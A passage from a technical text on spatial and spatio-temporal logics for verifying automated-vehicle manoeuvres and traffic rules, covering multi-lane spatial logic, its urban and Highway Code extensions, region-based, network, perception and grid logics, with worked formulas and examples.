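The temporal formulas above use predicates such as "the left lane is free", which another program evaluates. The formulas do not describe where the lanes run or which cars are on them. Multi-lane spatial logic (MLSL) describes this layout in the formula itself. Hilscher, Linker and colleagues introduced it in 2011, in *An Abstract Model for Proving Safety of Multi-Lane Traffic Manoeuvres*, to prove that cars changing lanes on a motorway do not collide.

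Every car in the model holds a reservation, a stretch of lane that starts at the car's rear bumper and covers its length plus its braking distance. As long as no two reservations overlap, every car can brake to a standstill at any moment without reaching another, so the logic expresses "there are no collisions" as "all reservations are disjoint". Speed and braking rate affect only the length of a reservation, which the logic takes as given. Linker (2015) points out in *Proofs for Traffic Safety* that deriving the space each car needs from differential equations made earlier proofs far more complicated.

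Disjoint reservations are a stricter requirement than the safe distance in the running example. The ego at 30 m/s needs 120 m to stop, including its reaction time, so its reservation reaches 120 m beyond its front bumper. The reservation of the car ahead starts only 60 m away, so the two overlap. The safe-distance formula still left a margin of 2.5 m because it subtracts the 62.5 m that the car ahead travels while braking. Disjoint reservations would protect the ego even if the car ahead stopped instantly.

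### Snapshots, views and sensors

A traffic snapshot describes the whole road at one moment. It consists of five functions:

| Function | Value for a car C |
|---|---|
| res(C) | The lanes that C reserves: one, or two during a lane change |
| clm(C) | The neighbouring lane that C claims, if any |
| pos(C) | The position of C's rear along the road |
| spd(C) | Its speed |
| acc(C) | Its acceleration |

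A claim, which signals a car's planned lane change, is as long as the car's reservation. The snapshot changes when time passes, when a car changes its acceleration, or when a car makes or withdraws a claim or a reservation.

A formula describes only one car's view of the snapshot, V = (L, X, E), where L is a set of adjacent lanes, X an interval of positions and E the car that owns the view. The standard view contains all lanes and extends a distance h, the horizon, ahead of and behind E. Hilscher and colleagues choose h so that even the fastest car with the weakest brakes can stop within it.

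The sensor function Ω_E gives the length of each car as E perceives it. With what Hilscher and colleagues call perfect knowledge, this is the full length of the reservation, including the braking distance. In their more realistic version, E knows its own braking distance but perceives only the physical length of other cars.

### Cutting up the road

MLSL has three spatial atoms and two "chop" operators, which cut a view into smaller views:

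| Formula | True on a view when |
|---|---|
| free | The view is a single lane of positive length with no claim or reservation inside it. |
| re(c) | The view is a single lane of positive length, and the reservation of car c fills it completely. |
| cl(c) | The same is true of the claim of car c. |
| φ₁ ⌢ φ₂ | Some point divides the view into a rear part where φ₁ is true and a front part where φ₂ is true. |
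| φ₂ written above φ₁ | Some line between lanes divides the view into lower lanes where φ₁ is true and upper lanes where φ₂ is true. |

The logic also includes ¬, ∧, ∨, equality and the quantifier ∃c ("there is a car c"). A single formula can therefore cover all surrounding vehicles, unlike in the temporal logics.

In an example from Linker and Hilscher (2015), *Proof Theory of a Multi-Lane Spatial Logic*, four cars drive on three lanes. Car A is changing lanes and so reserves two of them, and the ego car, E, plans to move from lane 2 to lane 1.

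| Lane | Reservations and claims, by position |
|---|---|
| 3 | C reserves 2 to 9 |
| 2 | E reserves 14 to 27, A reserves 28 to 38 |
| 1 | B reserves 3.5 to 15, E claims 14 to 27, A reserves 28 to 38 |

E's view contains lanes 1 and 2 between positions 12 and 42. Car C is outside it, and only the last part of B's reservation is inside. Consider this formula, in which the variable a stands for car A:

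$$\begin{pmatrix}\text{free}\frown re(\text{ego})\frown\text{free}\frown re(a)\frown\text{free}\\ \text{true}\end{pmatrix}$$

We can check the formula by first separating the two lanes. The lower line, "true", places no condition on lane 1. Cutting lane 2 at 14, 27, 28 and 38 gives five pieces that are, in order, free, filled by E, free, filled by A, and free, so the formula is true. If A's reservation started at 27 instead, the middle piece would have no length and the formula would be false.

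Usually the exact sequence of cars does not matter. The operator ⟨φ⟩, "somewhere φ", states only that φ is true on some part of the view. It cuts away everything else:

$$\langle\varphi\rangle \equiv \text{true}\frown\begin{pmatrix}\text{true}\\ \varphi\\ \text{true}\end{pmatrix}\frown\text{true}.$$

In the scene, ⟨cl(ego) ∧ re(b)⟩ is true, because E's claim and B's reservation both fill lane 1 between 14 and 15. The brackets must enclose the whole conjunction to express this overlap, since ⟨cl(ego)⟩ ∧ ⟨re(b)⟩ would be true even if the claim and the reservation were far apart.

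### Changing lanes

Two formulas are enough to control a lane change. The collision check states that the ego's reservation overlaps with no other:

$$cc \equiv \neg\exists c: c\neq\text{ego}\wedge\langle re(\text{ego})\wedge re(c)\rangle.$$

The potential-collision check is true of a car c if the ego's claim overlaps with c's reservation or claim:

$$pc(c) \equiv c\neq\text{ego}\wedge\langle cl(\text{ego})\wedge(re(c)\vee cl(c))\rangle.$$

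Hilscher and colleagues write the lane-change controller as a timed automaton, a diagram of states and transitions in which formulas and clocks determine when the controller may move from one state to another. It works in five steps:

1. **Claim.** The ego drives on one lane, with cc true, and claims a neighbouring lane.
2. **Check.** If pc(c) is true of any car c, the ego withdraws its claim. Otherwise it may keep the claim for a limited time, but still has to withdraw it if an overlap appears.
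3. **Reserve.** If there is still no overlap, the ego turns its claim into a reservation. It now holds both lanes.
4. **Move.** The ego crosses to the new lane, which takes at most a fixed time t_lc.
5. **Release.** It gives up its reservation on the old lane.

In the scene, E fails the check because of B. Moving over might not cause a crash, but E would enter the space B needs for braking. The rules for updating snapshots allow this, and Linker and Hilscher use E's reservation of lane 1 as an example of a possible transition. Only the controller excludes it. Hilscher and colleagues prove that the controller keeps all reservations disjoint for any number of cars, provided each car also has a controller that keeps its distance from the car in front.

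The original automaton sets no minimum time between claims. In Schwammberger's UPPAAL model, two competing cars could therefore repeat their claims endlessly without any time passing, so a third car with an empty lane beside it never got to move. Her repair also includes a short compulsory wait after each claim.

Without perfect knowledge, the potential-collision check is too weak. Suppose that B's body is 4 units long and occupies 3.5 to 7.5, and the rest of its reservation is braking distance. E's sensors then show free road between B and E's claim. In the second version of the controller, E broadcasts a request, and a car behind it on the target lane can act as a helper. E looks for a helper with the formula

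$$\langle re(c)\frown\text{free}\frown cl(\text{ego})\rangle,$$

and each car that receives the request evaluates the same formula with the roles exchanged. For E the formula is true of B. For B, which knows its own braking distance, it is false, because B's reservation reaches past the start of E's claim. B does not answer. After a fixed time E still detects a car behind its claim, and withdraws.

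If there had been enough room, B would have answered "yes" and then kept other cars out of the gap until E had finished. But if E's view still started at position 12, B's body would lie outside it, and E would treat the lane as empty. Hilscher and colleagues therefore require a horizon at least as long as the longest possible reservation.

### Oncoming traffic and measured lengths

Hilscher and colleagues originally included lengths in MLSL, but found to their surprise that neither the motorway controllers nor the proofs used them. Overtaking on a two-way road requires lengths, because the driver has to know whether the free stretch is long enough. In *Proving Safety of Traffic Manoeuvres on Country Roads*, Hilscher, Linker and Olderog therefore added the term ℓ, the length of the current view, and gave each car a direction. The sensor function returns a negative length for oncoming cars,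 so that their reservations extend the other way.

Before overtaking, the ego claims the oncoming lane and checks

$$\langle cl(\text{ego})\frown(\text{free}\wedge\ell=k)\rangle.$$

The distance k covers moving out, passing and moving back, plus the furthest that an oncoming car could travel in the meantime. A second formula checks that there is room to return in front of the slower car. The ego then announces that it is overtaking, after which the slower car must keep its speed constant and refuse other cars' requests to move into the gap ahead of it.

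A car travelling at 100 km/h takes about 17 seconds to pass one travelling at 80 km/h and covers roughly 500 m in that time. Hilscher and colleagues arrive at a horizon of about 1.5 km and assume perfect knowledge within it, which they admit would require very powerful sensors.

The printed definition of "free" checks whether any car occupies the same positions along the road, but mistakenly doesn't check whether that car is in the same lane. Taken literally, the definition makes the oncoming lane beside the slow car "not free", so no car could ever overtake.

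Linker and Hilscher define "free" differently in EMLSL, their extended version of the logic, and this definition does not have the problem:

$$\text{free}\equiv \ell>0\;\wedge\;\omega=1\;\wedge\;\forall c\;\square_\ell(\neg cl(c)\wedge\neg re(c)).$$

Here ω is the number of lanes in the view, and □_ℓ means "on every part of this stretch".

EMLSL also has dynamic operators, which describe what is true after a change. The formula □_{r(c)} φ states that φ is true after car c turns its claim into a reservation, and there are similar operators for making a claim and for withdrawing a claim or a reservation. □_τ φ states that φ is true after any period of driving, however the cars accelerate or brake during it. A controller that keeps its distance can then itself be a formula, here for a single lane:

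$$(re(\text{ego})\frown\text{free})\;\Rightarrow\;\square_\tau\,(re(\text{ego})\frown\text{free}).$$

One EMLSL formula means that if there is free road in front of the ego car's reservation now, there always will be. Linker and Hilscher explain that □_τ has to include changes of acceleration as well as the passing of time. Otherwise no car could brake, and the formula would require every car ahead to be at least as fast as the ego car already. On several lanes, the formula must also specify which lane it refers to. If it used "somewhere" on both sides of the implication, a car with reservations on two lanes could satisfy it with free road in front of only one of them. The additional operators allow safety proofs inside the logic, but no program can decide for every EMLSL formula whether it is satisfiable.

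### Crossings

At a junction the lanes do not run side by side, so there is no obvious way to cut a view into lanes. Hilscher and Schwammberger's urban version, UMLSL, represents the road network as a graph of lanes and crossing segments. *Imperfect Knowledge in Autonomous Urban Traffic Manoeuvres* (Schwammberger, 2017) describes a junction of two two-lane roads with four such segments. In right-hand traffic, a car turning left passes through three of them. The logic joins the car's approach lane, these three segments and its exit lane into one straight "virtual lane". The chop operators then work as they do on a motorway, and a new atom cs marks the parts in the crossing.

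Cars change direction inside a junction, so positions there have no single orientation. UMLSL therefore treats each crossing segment as either fully occupied or empty. A car claims all the segments it needs at once, and may not do so while changing lanes. These rules are simple but cautious. For example, two oncoming cars that both turn left each need three of the four segments, so they share at least two and must go one after the other, even at a junction where drivers would normally turn in front of each other.

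If the ego car perceives only the physical size of other cars, it needs more than a view along its own path, because a car approaching from the side may still be some way off when its braking distance already reaches into the junction. Schwammberger gives the ego car a separate virtual view for each of the three other roads and has it communicate with every car on or approaching the junction.

### A Highway Code rule

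UMLSL only contains automated cars. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (Schwammberger and Alves, 2021) adds two atoms to express British junction rules: ob(o) for a static object, such as a stop sign, and ru(c) for the space reserved by a non-automated road user, such as a cyclist or a human driver. It also adds a function that switches a car between automated and human control. The extended logic is called Urban Spatial Logic for Traffic Rules (USL-TR).

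They formalised three of the 14 junction rules in the 2017 text of the Highway Code. Rule 170 has four parts. In the formulas, sg(E) stands for free ∧ ℓ ≥ size_E, a gap at least as long as the car E needs, and d_p is the distance at which E must react to a pedestrian.

| Rule 170 | Formula |
|---|---|
| Watch out for road users. | ¬∃c: pc(c) |
| Give way to pedestrians who are crossing. | pa(E) ≡ ⟨re(E) ⌢ (free ∧ ℓ < d_p) ⌢ ob(Ped)⟩ detects them. |
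| Look all around before emerging. | ⟨(re(E) ∧ cs) ⌢ (¬cs ∧ sg(E))⟩ ∧ ¬∃c: pc(c) ∧ ¬pa(E) |
| Wait for a safe gap. | ⟨(re(E) ∧ ¬cs) ⌢ (free ∧ ¬cs) ⌢ (sg(E) ∧ cs)⟩ |

The last formula describes a car still in its lane, then some free road before the junction, then a large enough gap on the junction.

Two of these formulas do not quite work as intended. Schwammberger and Alves took pc(c) from UMLSL and meant it to cover cyclists and human drivers too, but in USL-TR the atom re(c) is true only of automated cars. As written, the check does not detect a cyclist whose reserved space crosses the ego's claimed path. Its final bracket should be re(c) ∨ ru(c) ∨ cl(c).

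The pedestrian formula has a different gap. It requires a positive length of free road between the ego's reservation and the pedestrian. If someone steps onto the road within the ego's braking distance, the reservation already covers that spot, so pa(E) is false when braking is most urgent. Schwammberger and Alves assume that the car can always stop in time, which excludes this case. Adding "∨ ⟨re(E) ⌢ ob(Ped)⟩" to the formula would cover it.

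A USL-TR formula describes a single snapshot, so it cannot express "until" or make a car give way. Timed automata can do both. The automaton for the pedestrian rule has two states. When pa(E) becomes true, the car decelerates and moves to the second state. It stays there until pa(E) becomes false, then accelerates and returns to the first state.

Alves and Schwammberger (2022), in *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification of Timed Automata*, propose to turn sets of traffic rules into such automata. They draw each rule as a flowchart, then add USL-TR formulas and clocks. Their automaton for Rule 170 has four states: away from the junction, at the junction, checking for a gap, and on the junction. To begin checking for a gap, the car must have no potential collision and no pedestrian ahead. To enter the junction, it must still satisfy both conditions and have found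 a gap; otherwise it goes back and starts again. A clock sets a minimum time for the check because perception and decisions take time.

Alves and Schwammberger chose automata because a model checker such as UPPAAL can run several in parallel and search for conflicts between rules. Their example is the rule to stop at a red light and the rule that lets drivers turn on red at a green arrow. When they published the proposal, they had not yet carried out this search and had no solution for broken equipment, such as a defective traffic light that would keep a car waiting forever.

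Another approach builds the time limits into the logic. *Enforcing Timing Properties in Motorway Traffic* (Bischopink, 2023) uses a timed version of MLSL in which each car announces its next actions and the monitors in the cars permit or refuse them.

### What the lanes leave out

MLSL represents a car's location as a lane number and a position along that lane. It does not represent curves, lane width or where a car is within its lane. A motorcycle riding beside a car in the same lane therefore counts as a collision. A car that drifts halfway across the line still counts as being in its own lane until it reserves the next one. *Traffic Scenario Logic* (2024), which presents a rival language for urban traffic, objects more generally to describing space by road segments or grid cells.

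USL-TR also does not model the pavement. It represents a pedestrian who wants to cross as a point on each lane of the road. It does not distinguish someone waiting at the kerb from someone already walking, although the 2017 text of Rule 170 gives priority only to people who have started to cross. Formulas cannot describe which way the person is going. Schwammberger and Alves leave the roadside to future work.

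Perception is exact in all these versions. The sensor function may return a car's physical length instead of its full reservation, but it never returns a wrong length, and every car within the view is detected. *Hybrid Multi-Lane Spatial Logic* (Linker, 2017) makes the type of sensor a parameter of a formalisation in Isabelle and shows how to adapt the controller's rules to weaker sensors. This parameter describes what a sensor can measure but does not describe how often the sensor is wrong. Claims raise a similar problem, since a human driver who changes lanes without signalling never makes one.

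MLSL's spatial formulas do not describe how a car brakes or steers. Hilscher and colleagues leave this to a distance controller, which they assume every car has but do not construct. In Schwammberger's UPPAAL model, all cars drive at the same constant speed, so the distances between them never change. Her safety check therefore covers collisions caused by lane changes, but not rear-end collisions.

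## Logics that describe space and time together

MLSL formulas mostly describe the road at one moment, and timed automata supply the order of events. Other logics combine spatial and temporal operators in the same formula. They differ mainly in whether they represent space as regions, a network of locations, boxes in a camera image or the cells of a grid.

### Regions that touch and overlap

A simple way to add space to LTL is to use relations between regions as predicates. A region is any area, such as a lane, a pedestrian crossing or the patch of road under a car. The best-known set of relations is RCC-8 (from "region connection calculus"), which goes back to Egenhofer and Franzosa (1991) and to Randell, Cui and Cohn (1992). Any two regions stand in exactly one of its eight relations:

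| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| DC(X, Y) | X and Y have no point in common. | The car has not reached the crossing. |
| EC(X, Y) | They touch only at their edges. | Its bumper is exactly at the edge of the crossing. |
| PO(X, Y) | They overlap, and neither contains the other. | The car is halfway across a lane line. |
| TPP(X, Y) | X lies inside Y and touches its edge. | The car is in its lane, right up against the line. |
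| NTPP(X, Y) | X lies inside Y without touching its edge. | The car is in the middle of its lane. |
| TPPi(X, Y), NTPPi(X, Y) | The last two with X and Y exchanged. | The lane contains the car. |
| EQ(X, Y) | They are the same region. | The car fills a parking bay exactly. |

Gabelaia, Kontchakov and colleagues (2011), in *Combining Spatial and Temporal Logics*, examine what LTL can express with such predicates. A duty to signal while changing lanes, for instance, becomes

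$$\square\big(PO(\text{ego},\text{left lane}) \Rightarrow \text{indicator on}\big).$$

The trigger is true while the ego car is partly in the left lane, so a car that drifts halfway across the line without signalling breaks the rule. In MLSL, it would still count as driving in its own lane.

Formulas can also describe how regions move. An example of Gabelaia and colleagues concerns two images on a computer screen, which cannot go from being apart to overlapping without first touching:

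$$DC(A,B) \Rightarrow \big(X\,DC(A,B) \vee X\,EC(A,B)\big).$$

This assumption is reasonable for images that move one pixel at a time but fails for recorded traffic. A car travelling at 30 m/s and recorded at ten states per second moves 3 m between states, so it can be 2 m short of a crossing in one state and 1 m onto it in the next.

RCC-8 does not measure distance, so DC is true whether two cars are a centimetre or a kilometre apart. In the formulas above, the temporal operators apply only to whole relations, not to single regions, so the formulas cannot compare where something is now with where it will be later, as in "the cyclist's current position overlaps their position in an hour". Some logics allow such comparisons, but if they allow them without restriction, no program can decide for every formula whether it is satisfiable.

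Even a stop sign requires this comparison. da Silva (2022), in *Monitoring Road Traffic Rules with Spatio-Temporal Properties*, formalised four road rules for a T-junction used by cars, pedestrians and trams, in a version of LTL that includes distances between regions. When a car reaches the stop sign, the region it occupies in the next state must equal the region it occupies now:

$$\square\big((\text{at stop sign} \wedge \neg\,\text{already stopped}) \Rightarrow EQ(\text{ego},\, X\,\text{ego})\big).$$

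Without "already stopped", the car could never drive on. The rule accepts a stop lasting one time step, perhaps a tenth of a second, whereas Maierhofer and colleagues required three seconds. Da Silva's tool translates the formula, the map and the trace into input for an SMT solver, which checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. The traces come from a driving simulator. Testing whether positions are exactly equal works better on simulated data than on real measurements, which fluctuate even when a car stands still.

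### Networks of locations

Some rules concern a whole fleet. For example, if warehouse robots relay stop commands by radio, every robot needs a chain of working radios connecting it to a base station. Spatio-Temporal Reach and Escape Logic (STREL) represents such a fleet as a network of locations with distances between them. *Mining Interpretable Spatio-temporal Logic Properties for Spatially Distributed Systems* (2021) dates STREL to a 2017 paper by Bartocci and colleagues and describes it as STL with two added operators, "reach" and "escape". Each formula is true or false at a given location and time.

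The formula φ₁ R_[a,b] φ₂ ("reach") is true at a location if some route leads from there to a location where φ₂ is true, φ₁ is true at every location before it, and the length of the route is between a and b. The rule for the robots is then

$$\square\big(\text{radio works}\; R_{[0,200]}\;\text{base station}\big),$$

with distances in metres. It has to be true at every robot's location.

The formula E_[a,b] φ ("escape") is true if a route leads away through locations where φ is true and ends at a distance between a and b. *A Logic for Monitoring Dynamic Networks of Spatially-distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) explains that "reach" measures distance along the route, while "escape" measures the shortest path between its two ends. For example, if six robots with working radios stand in a ring, each 10 m from the next, a message can travel 50 m around the ring to the sender's neighbour.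 This route satisfies "reach" with the interval [40, 60]. "Escape" with the same interval is false everywhere, because the shortest path between any two robots is at most 30 m.

STREL's other spatial operators are abbreviations. *Monitoring Spatially Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems with Alternating Finite Automata* (2025) describes "somewhere" and "everywhere" as referring to some or all locations within a given distance, and "surround" as true inside a φ₁ region enclosed by a φ₂ region. With "somewhere", a rule can require every robot to slow down if a person is within 10 m of it.

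### Boxes in a camera image

All the traffic rules so far assume that the car detects its surroundings correctly. In 2018 an automated Uber test car hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Several sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the software kept changing its classification and so could not predict the pedestrian's path. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) derives from this accident the requirement that the system assign a class to each new object within a second and keep that class until the object disappears. In six frames from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, an image classifier broke this rule by relabelling a cyclist as a pedestrian in the third frame.

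STL is poorly suited to such data. It describes real-valued signals, whereas each frame contains a changing set of objects. As *PerceMon* (2021), a tool for monitoring perception while the system runs, points out, every object has an identifier and a category as well as a bounding box and a confidence value. Hekmatnejad and colleagues' spatio-temporal perception logic (STPL) therefore has quantifiers over objects, functions for their attributes, and set operations on their boxes. The following formula requires every car's box to overlap with its own position in the next frame by at least a tenth of its area:

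$$\square\,\forall id\,\big(C(id)=\text{car} \Rightarrow \text{Area}(\sigma(id)\sqcap X^s\sigma(id)) \ge 0.1\cdot\text{Area}(\sigma(id))\big).$$

Here C(id) is the object's class, σ(id) is the set of points in its box, ⊓ is intersection, and Xˢ gives the same set one frame later. If a box 100 pixels wide moves 40 pixels sideways, 60% of it overlaps its previous position and the formula is true. If it moves 95 pixels, only 5% overlaps, and the camera may be too slow or the tracker may have confused two cars. In the last frame Xˢ gives the empty set, so the formula is false there even if the perception system is perfect, and a rule writer has to exempt that frame.

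Unlike the LTL formulas over RCC-8, STPL can compare a region with its own later position. The operator □ˢ forms the intersection of a region over time. Hekmatnejad and colleagues illustrate it with a region that moves through four frames. The region contains some point in every frame, but no single point is in it in all four, because the first and last positions are too far apart to overlap.

Checks like these do not need human-labelled answers, and Hekmatnejad and colleagues used them to find contradictory labels in public datasets. However, the checks can only find inconsistencies. A system that classifies a pedestrian as a cyclist in every frame satisfies the requirement that an object's class stay the same. So does a tracker that assigns a new identifier whenever the class changes, because each identifier then keeps its class. Hekmatnejad and colleagues assume that the tracker assigns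 identifiers correctly.

### Named cars on a grid

Planning on motorways often requires knowing only the order of the cars and which lane each is in. *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the road into a grid whose columns are lanes. Its logic, HSTL, refines MLSL's approach of naming vehicles' positions and adds the temporal operators of LTL.

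HSTL traces are finite. In each state, every vehicle name refers to exactly one cell, while an ordinary proposition, such as "hazard", can be true in any number of cells. Whether a formula is true also depends on the viewpoint, the cell from which it is evaluated. The spatial operators move the viewpoint without moving any vehicle.

| Formula | True from a cell when |
|---|---|
| ego | The ego is in this cell now. |
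| Front φ | There is a cell directly ahead, and φ is true from there. |
| @_ego φ | φ is true from the cell where the ego is now. |
| ↓v φ | φ is true if v is a fixed name for this cell. |
| X φ | There is a next state, and φ is true in it from this same cell. |

Back, Left and Right work like Front, and "until", "always" and "eventually" work as in LTL. The binder ↓ makes it possible to compare positions over time. For example, the formula

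$$@_{ego}\downarrow v\; X\; @_{ego}\, v$$

means that the ego stays where it is for one step. It moves the viewpoint to the ego's cell, names that cell v, advances one state, moves the viewpoint to the ego's new cell and checks that this is still v.

### Not sharing a cell, and following safely

The basic safety rule is that two cars never share a cell:

$$\varphi_1 = \square\,@_{ego}\,\neg\text{other}.$$

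This rule is weaker than it looks. Two cars in neighbouring cells may be almost touching across the border between them, however large the cells are. To guarantee a gap of at least one cell length to a car ahead in the same lane, one would also need □ @_ego ¬Front other. The formula also checks only the states themselves, so two oncoming cars can swap cells from one state to the next and still satisfy it. The binder can exclude this case:

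$$\square\,@_{ego}\downarrow v\;@_{other}\downarrow w\;\neg X\,(@_{ego}\,w \wedge @_{other}\,v).$$

Tulcan and colleagues' formula for safe following uses a weak form of "next", written X̃ here, which is also true in the last state:

$$\begin{aligned}\varphi_2 ={}& @_{ego}\neg\text{Back}\,\text{true}\\ &\wedge\; \square\big(@_{other}\downarrow w\;\tilde X\,@_{other}(w \vee \text{Back}\,w)\big)\\ &\wedge\; \square\big(@_{ego}\downarrow v\;\tilde X\,@_{ego}((\neg\text{other}\wedge\text{Back}\,v)\vee(v\wedge\text{Front}\,\text{other}))\big).\end{aligned}$$

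According to the first line, there is no cell behind the ego, so it starts at the near end of the road. The second line lets the other car either stay in its cell or move one cell forward, in which case its old cell w is now directly behind it. The third line requires the ego to move forward into a cell that the other car does not occupy, or else to stay where it is with the other car directly ahead. The following trace on a single lane satisfies the formula:

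| State | Ego | Other car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cell 1 | cell 3 |
| 1 | cell 2 | cell 3 |
| 2 | cell 2 | cell 3 |
| 3 | cell 3 | cell 4 |

States 1 and 2 are identical, but the ego must stay after state 1 and move after state 2. The correct choice depends on what the other car does in the same step, so a controller that has to choose its move first cannot guarantee φ₂. If the third line checked whether the other car is directly ahead in the current state, the ego could follow the rule without predicting the other car's move, and would still be safe because the other car never reverses.

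φ₂ also allows both cars to start in the same cell. In the test code, Tulcan and colleagues add φ₁ as a separate requirement, which rules this out.

### Which operators commute

The order of some operators does not affect a formula's meaning. Front Right φ is equivalent to Right Front φ, because both lead to the same cell. ◇ Front φ is equivalent to Front ◇ φ, because the viewpoint stays in its cell as time passes. For the same reason, Front also commutes with "next" and "always", and the binder commutes with all the temporal operators.

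The operator @ does not commute with "eventually", because the ego may move. Suppose there is a permanent hazard in cell 2, and the ego moves from cell 1 to cell 2. Then

- ◇ @_ego hazard is true, because the ego eventually reaches the hazard.
- @_ego ◇ hazard is false, because it moves the viewpoint to the ego's present cell and waits there, and cell 1 never becomes hazardous.

A rule writer who confuses the order of □ and @_ego can make a serious mistake. The formula □ @_ego ¬hazard requires the ego to stay off every hazard. The formula @_ego □ ¬hazard only requires the cell where the ego started to remain free of hazards, so the ego may drive into a hazard anywhere else.

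The @ operator does not commute with the directions. @_ego Front φ describes the cell ahead of the ego. In Front @_ego φ, the move forward has almost no effect, because @ then moves the viewpoint to the ego. The binder does not commute with the directions either, since ↓v Front φ gives the name v to the present cell and Front ↓v φ gives it to the cell ahead.

### Three ways of searching for traces

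Tulcan and colleagues' programs take a grid, a formula and a maximum length, and return every trace up to that length that satisfies the formula. Checking one trace is quick, because the time grows at most with the length of the formula and the square of the length of the trace. The difficulty is the number of traces, and the three algorithms differ in how many they generate.

The baseline algorithm tries every placement of every car in every state. The optimized algorithm first discards all states that break a general condition, such as φ₁, and builds traces only from the rest. The motion algorithm builds traces one step at a time and also uses assumptions about movement, such as that a car is parked, keeps a fixed position relative to another car, or has only certain moves available. Tulcan and colleagues prove that the motion algorithm generates exactly the traces that satisfy the assumptions.

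Consider two cars on a grid of 5 by 3 cells, and traces of up to five states. There are 15 × 15 = 225 ways to place the cars in one state, so the baseline algorithm generates 225⁵ = 15¹⁰, or about 577 billion, traces of full length. Excluding shared cells reduces the placements to 210, which still leaves about 408 billion traces. Suppose instead that each car has two possible moves, such as staying or moving one cell forward. Each trace then has at most 2 × 2 = 4 continuations per step. If all 225 starting positions are allowed, the total for all lengths up to five is at most

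$$225\,(1+4+16+64+256) = 225\times 341 = 76{,}725.$$

Limiting the moves therefore helps far more than excluding collisions. The measured times, in seconds on a desktop workstation, fit this pattern:

| Scenario | Baseline | Optimized | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following, 6 cells, up to 3 states | 0.923 | 2.16 | 0.0977 |
| Following, 9 cells, up to 3 states | 14.7 | 11.9 | 0.686 |
| Crossing, 3 × 3 cells, up to 3 states | 15.9 | 18.4 | 0.121 |
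| Overtaking, 4 × 2 cells, up to 3 states | 11.1 | 1.58 | 0.266 |

The optimized algorithm does more work per trace than the baseline, so it is slower when it cannot discard enough traces. On larger problems, the baseline exceeded the ten-minute limit. The motion algorithm took 20.5 seconds for following on 18 cells.

In another scenario, a car joins a platoon, a group of cars driving in a line. The motion algorithm took 1.75 seconds for a platoon of two cars, 6.66 for three, 25.5 for four and 101.45 for five, so each additional car roughly quadrupled the time. Each platoon car has only one possible move but can start in any of the five cells in its lane. The formula prevents the joining car from entering an occupied cell but does not keep the platoon's cars apart, so the results include platoons in which several cars share one cell.

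These searches produce example traces, which can serve as test cases or as rough plans for a controller. They do not prove that the movement rules prevent collisions, because the programs treat φ₁ as another condition that a trace must satisfy. To test whether the movement rules are sufficient, one would search for a trace that satisfies them and violates φ₁. For φ₂, the search would immediately find the traces in which both cars start in the same cell.

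### Limits of the grid

Ordinary propositions make the search much slower. A car's name refers to one of the 15 cells of a 5 by 3 grid, but a hazard may be in any combination of cells, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possibilities per state. In the test with a hazard, the grid had only 2 by 2 cells. There are 16 ways to place the two cars and 16 to place the hazards, so there are 256 possible states and

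$$256 + 256^2 + 256^3 = 16{,}843{,}008$$

traces of up to three states. All three algorithms had to generate every one of them. A hazard that occupies a single cell is therefore better represented by a name, like a parked car.

Tulcan and colleagues intend the programs for offline use. A car's control loops typically run ten times per second, and even the motion algorithm needed almost a tenth of a second for three states on six cells.

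A finer grid would make the model more realistic but would quickly produce too many traces. With cells 5 m long, three lanes need 72 cells to cover the 120 m in which the ego of the running example can stop, and two cars can be placed in 5,184 ways. If each step lasts one second, a car travelling at up to 30 m/s moves zero to six cells and may also change lanes, which gives about 21 possible moves. For five states, the bound is almost 200 trillion traces. Limits on braking would exclude most of these, but the motion algorithm cannot apply them because it lists the same moves for a car at every speed.

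## How "and" and "or" combine predicates and safety margins

All of these logics combine short rules into longer ones with "and" and "or". Both words are easy to handle within a single state, but mistakes arise when a temporal or spatial operator precedes them, because "always" is an "and" over all moments and "eventually" is an "or" over all moments.

### Moving an operator inside the brackets

An operator can move inside the brackets if it is of the same kind as the connective there:

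$$\square(p\wedge q)\equiv\square p\wedge\square q,\qquad \Diamond(p\vee q)\equiv\Diamond p\vee\Diamond q,\qquad \langle p\vee q\rangle\equiv\langle p\rangle\vee\langle q\rangle.$$

The third law concerns MLSL's "somewhere", which is an "or" over all parts of a view. Hilscher and colleagues use this law in their safety proof. It allows a program to check the ego's claim against other cars' reservations and against their claims separately.

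With the other connective, the two formulas differ:

| Operator outside | Operator moved inside | Case that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| □(left lane ∨ right lane) | □ left lane ∨ □ right lane | A car changes lanes. Only the first formula is true. |
| ◇(at stop line ∧ standstill) | ◇ at stop line ∧ ◇ standstill | A car drives through the stop sign and parks later. Only the second is true. |
| ⟨free ∧ ℓ = 500⟩ | ⟨free⟩ ∧ ⟨ℓ = 500⟩ | A view 1 km long contains a single free stretch of 20 m. Only the second is true. |

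The first mistake makes a rule too strict by forbidding all lane changes, so someone will soon notice it. The other two make a rule too weak, and tests on lawful drives will not reveal them. Maierhofer and colleagues therefore put "line just ahead" and "standstill" inside the same operator in their stop-sign rule.

"Until" distributes over "and" on its left side, as "always" does, and over "or" on its right side, as "eventually" does. So (p ∧ q) U r is equivalent to (p U r) ∧ (q U r), and p U (q ∨ r) is equivalent to (p U q) ∨ (p U r).

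### Exceptions

An exception in the trigger ("and not E") is logically equivalent to one in the consequence ("or E"), but statistics about the two versions can differ. Suppose the trigger without the exception is true for 100 seconds of a drive, the exception applies for 60 of them, and the ego breaks the rule for 4 of the remaining 40. If the exception is in the trigger, the trigger is true for only 40 seconds, and the ego breaks the rule for 10% of that time. If it is in the consequence, the trigger is true for all 100 seconds, and the figure is 4%.

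When a rule has two exceptions, "or" joins them in the consequence, but "and" joins their negations in the trigger. Suppose a car may pass on the right in dense traffic or on an acceleration lane. The consequence ends in "∨ dense ∨ acceleration lane", while the trigger needs "∧ ¬dense ∧ ¬acceleration lane". If the trigger used "¬dense ∨ ¬acceleration lane" instead, the rule would exempt only cars on an acceleration lane in dense traffic.

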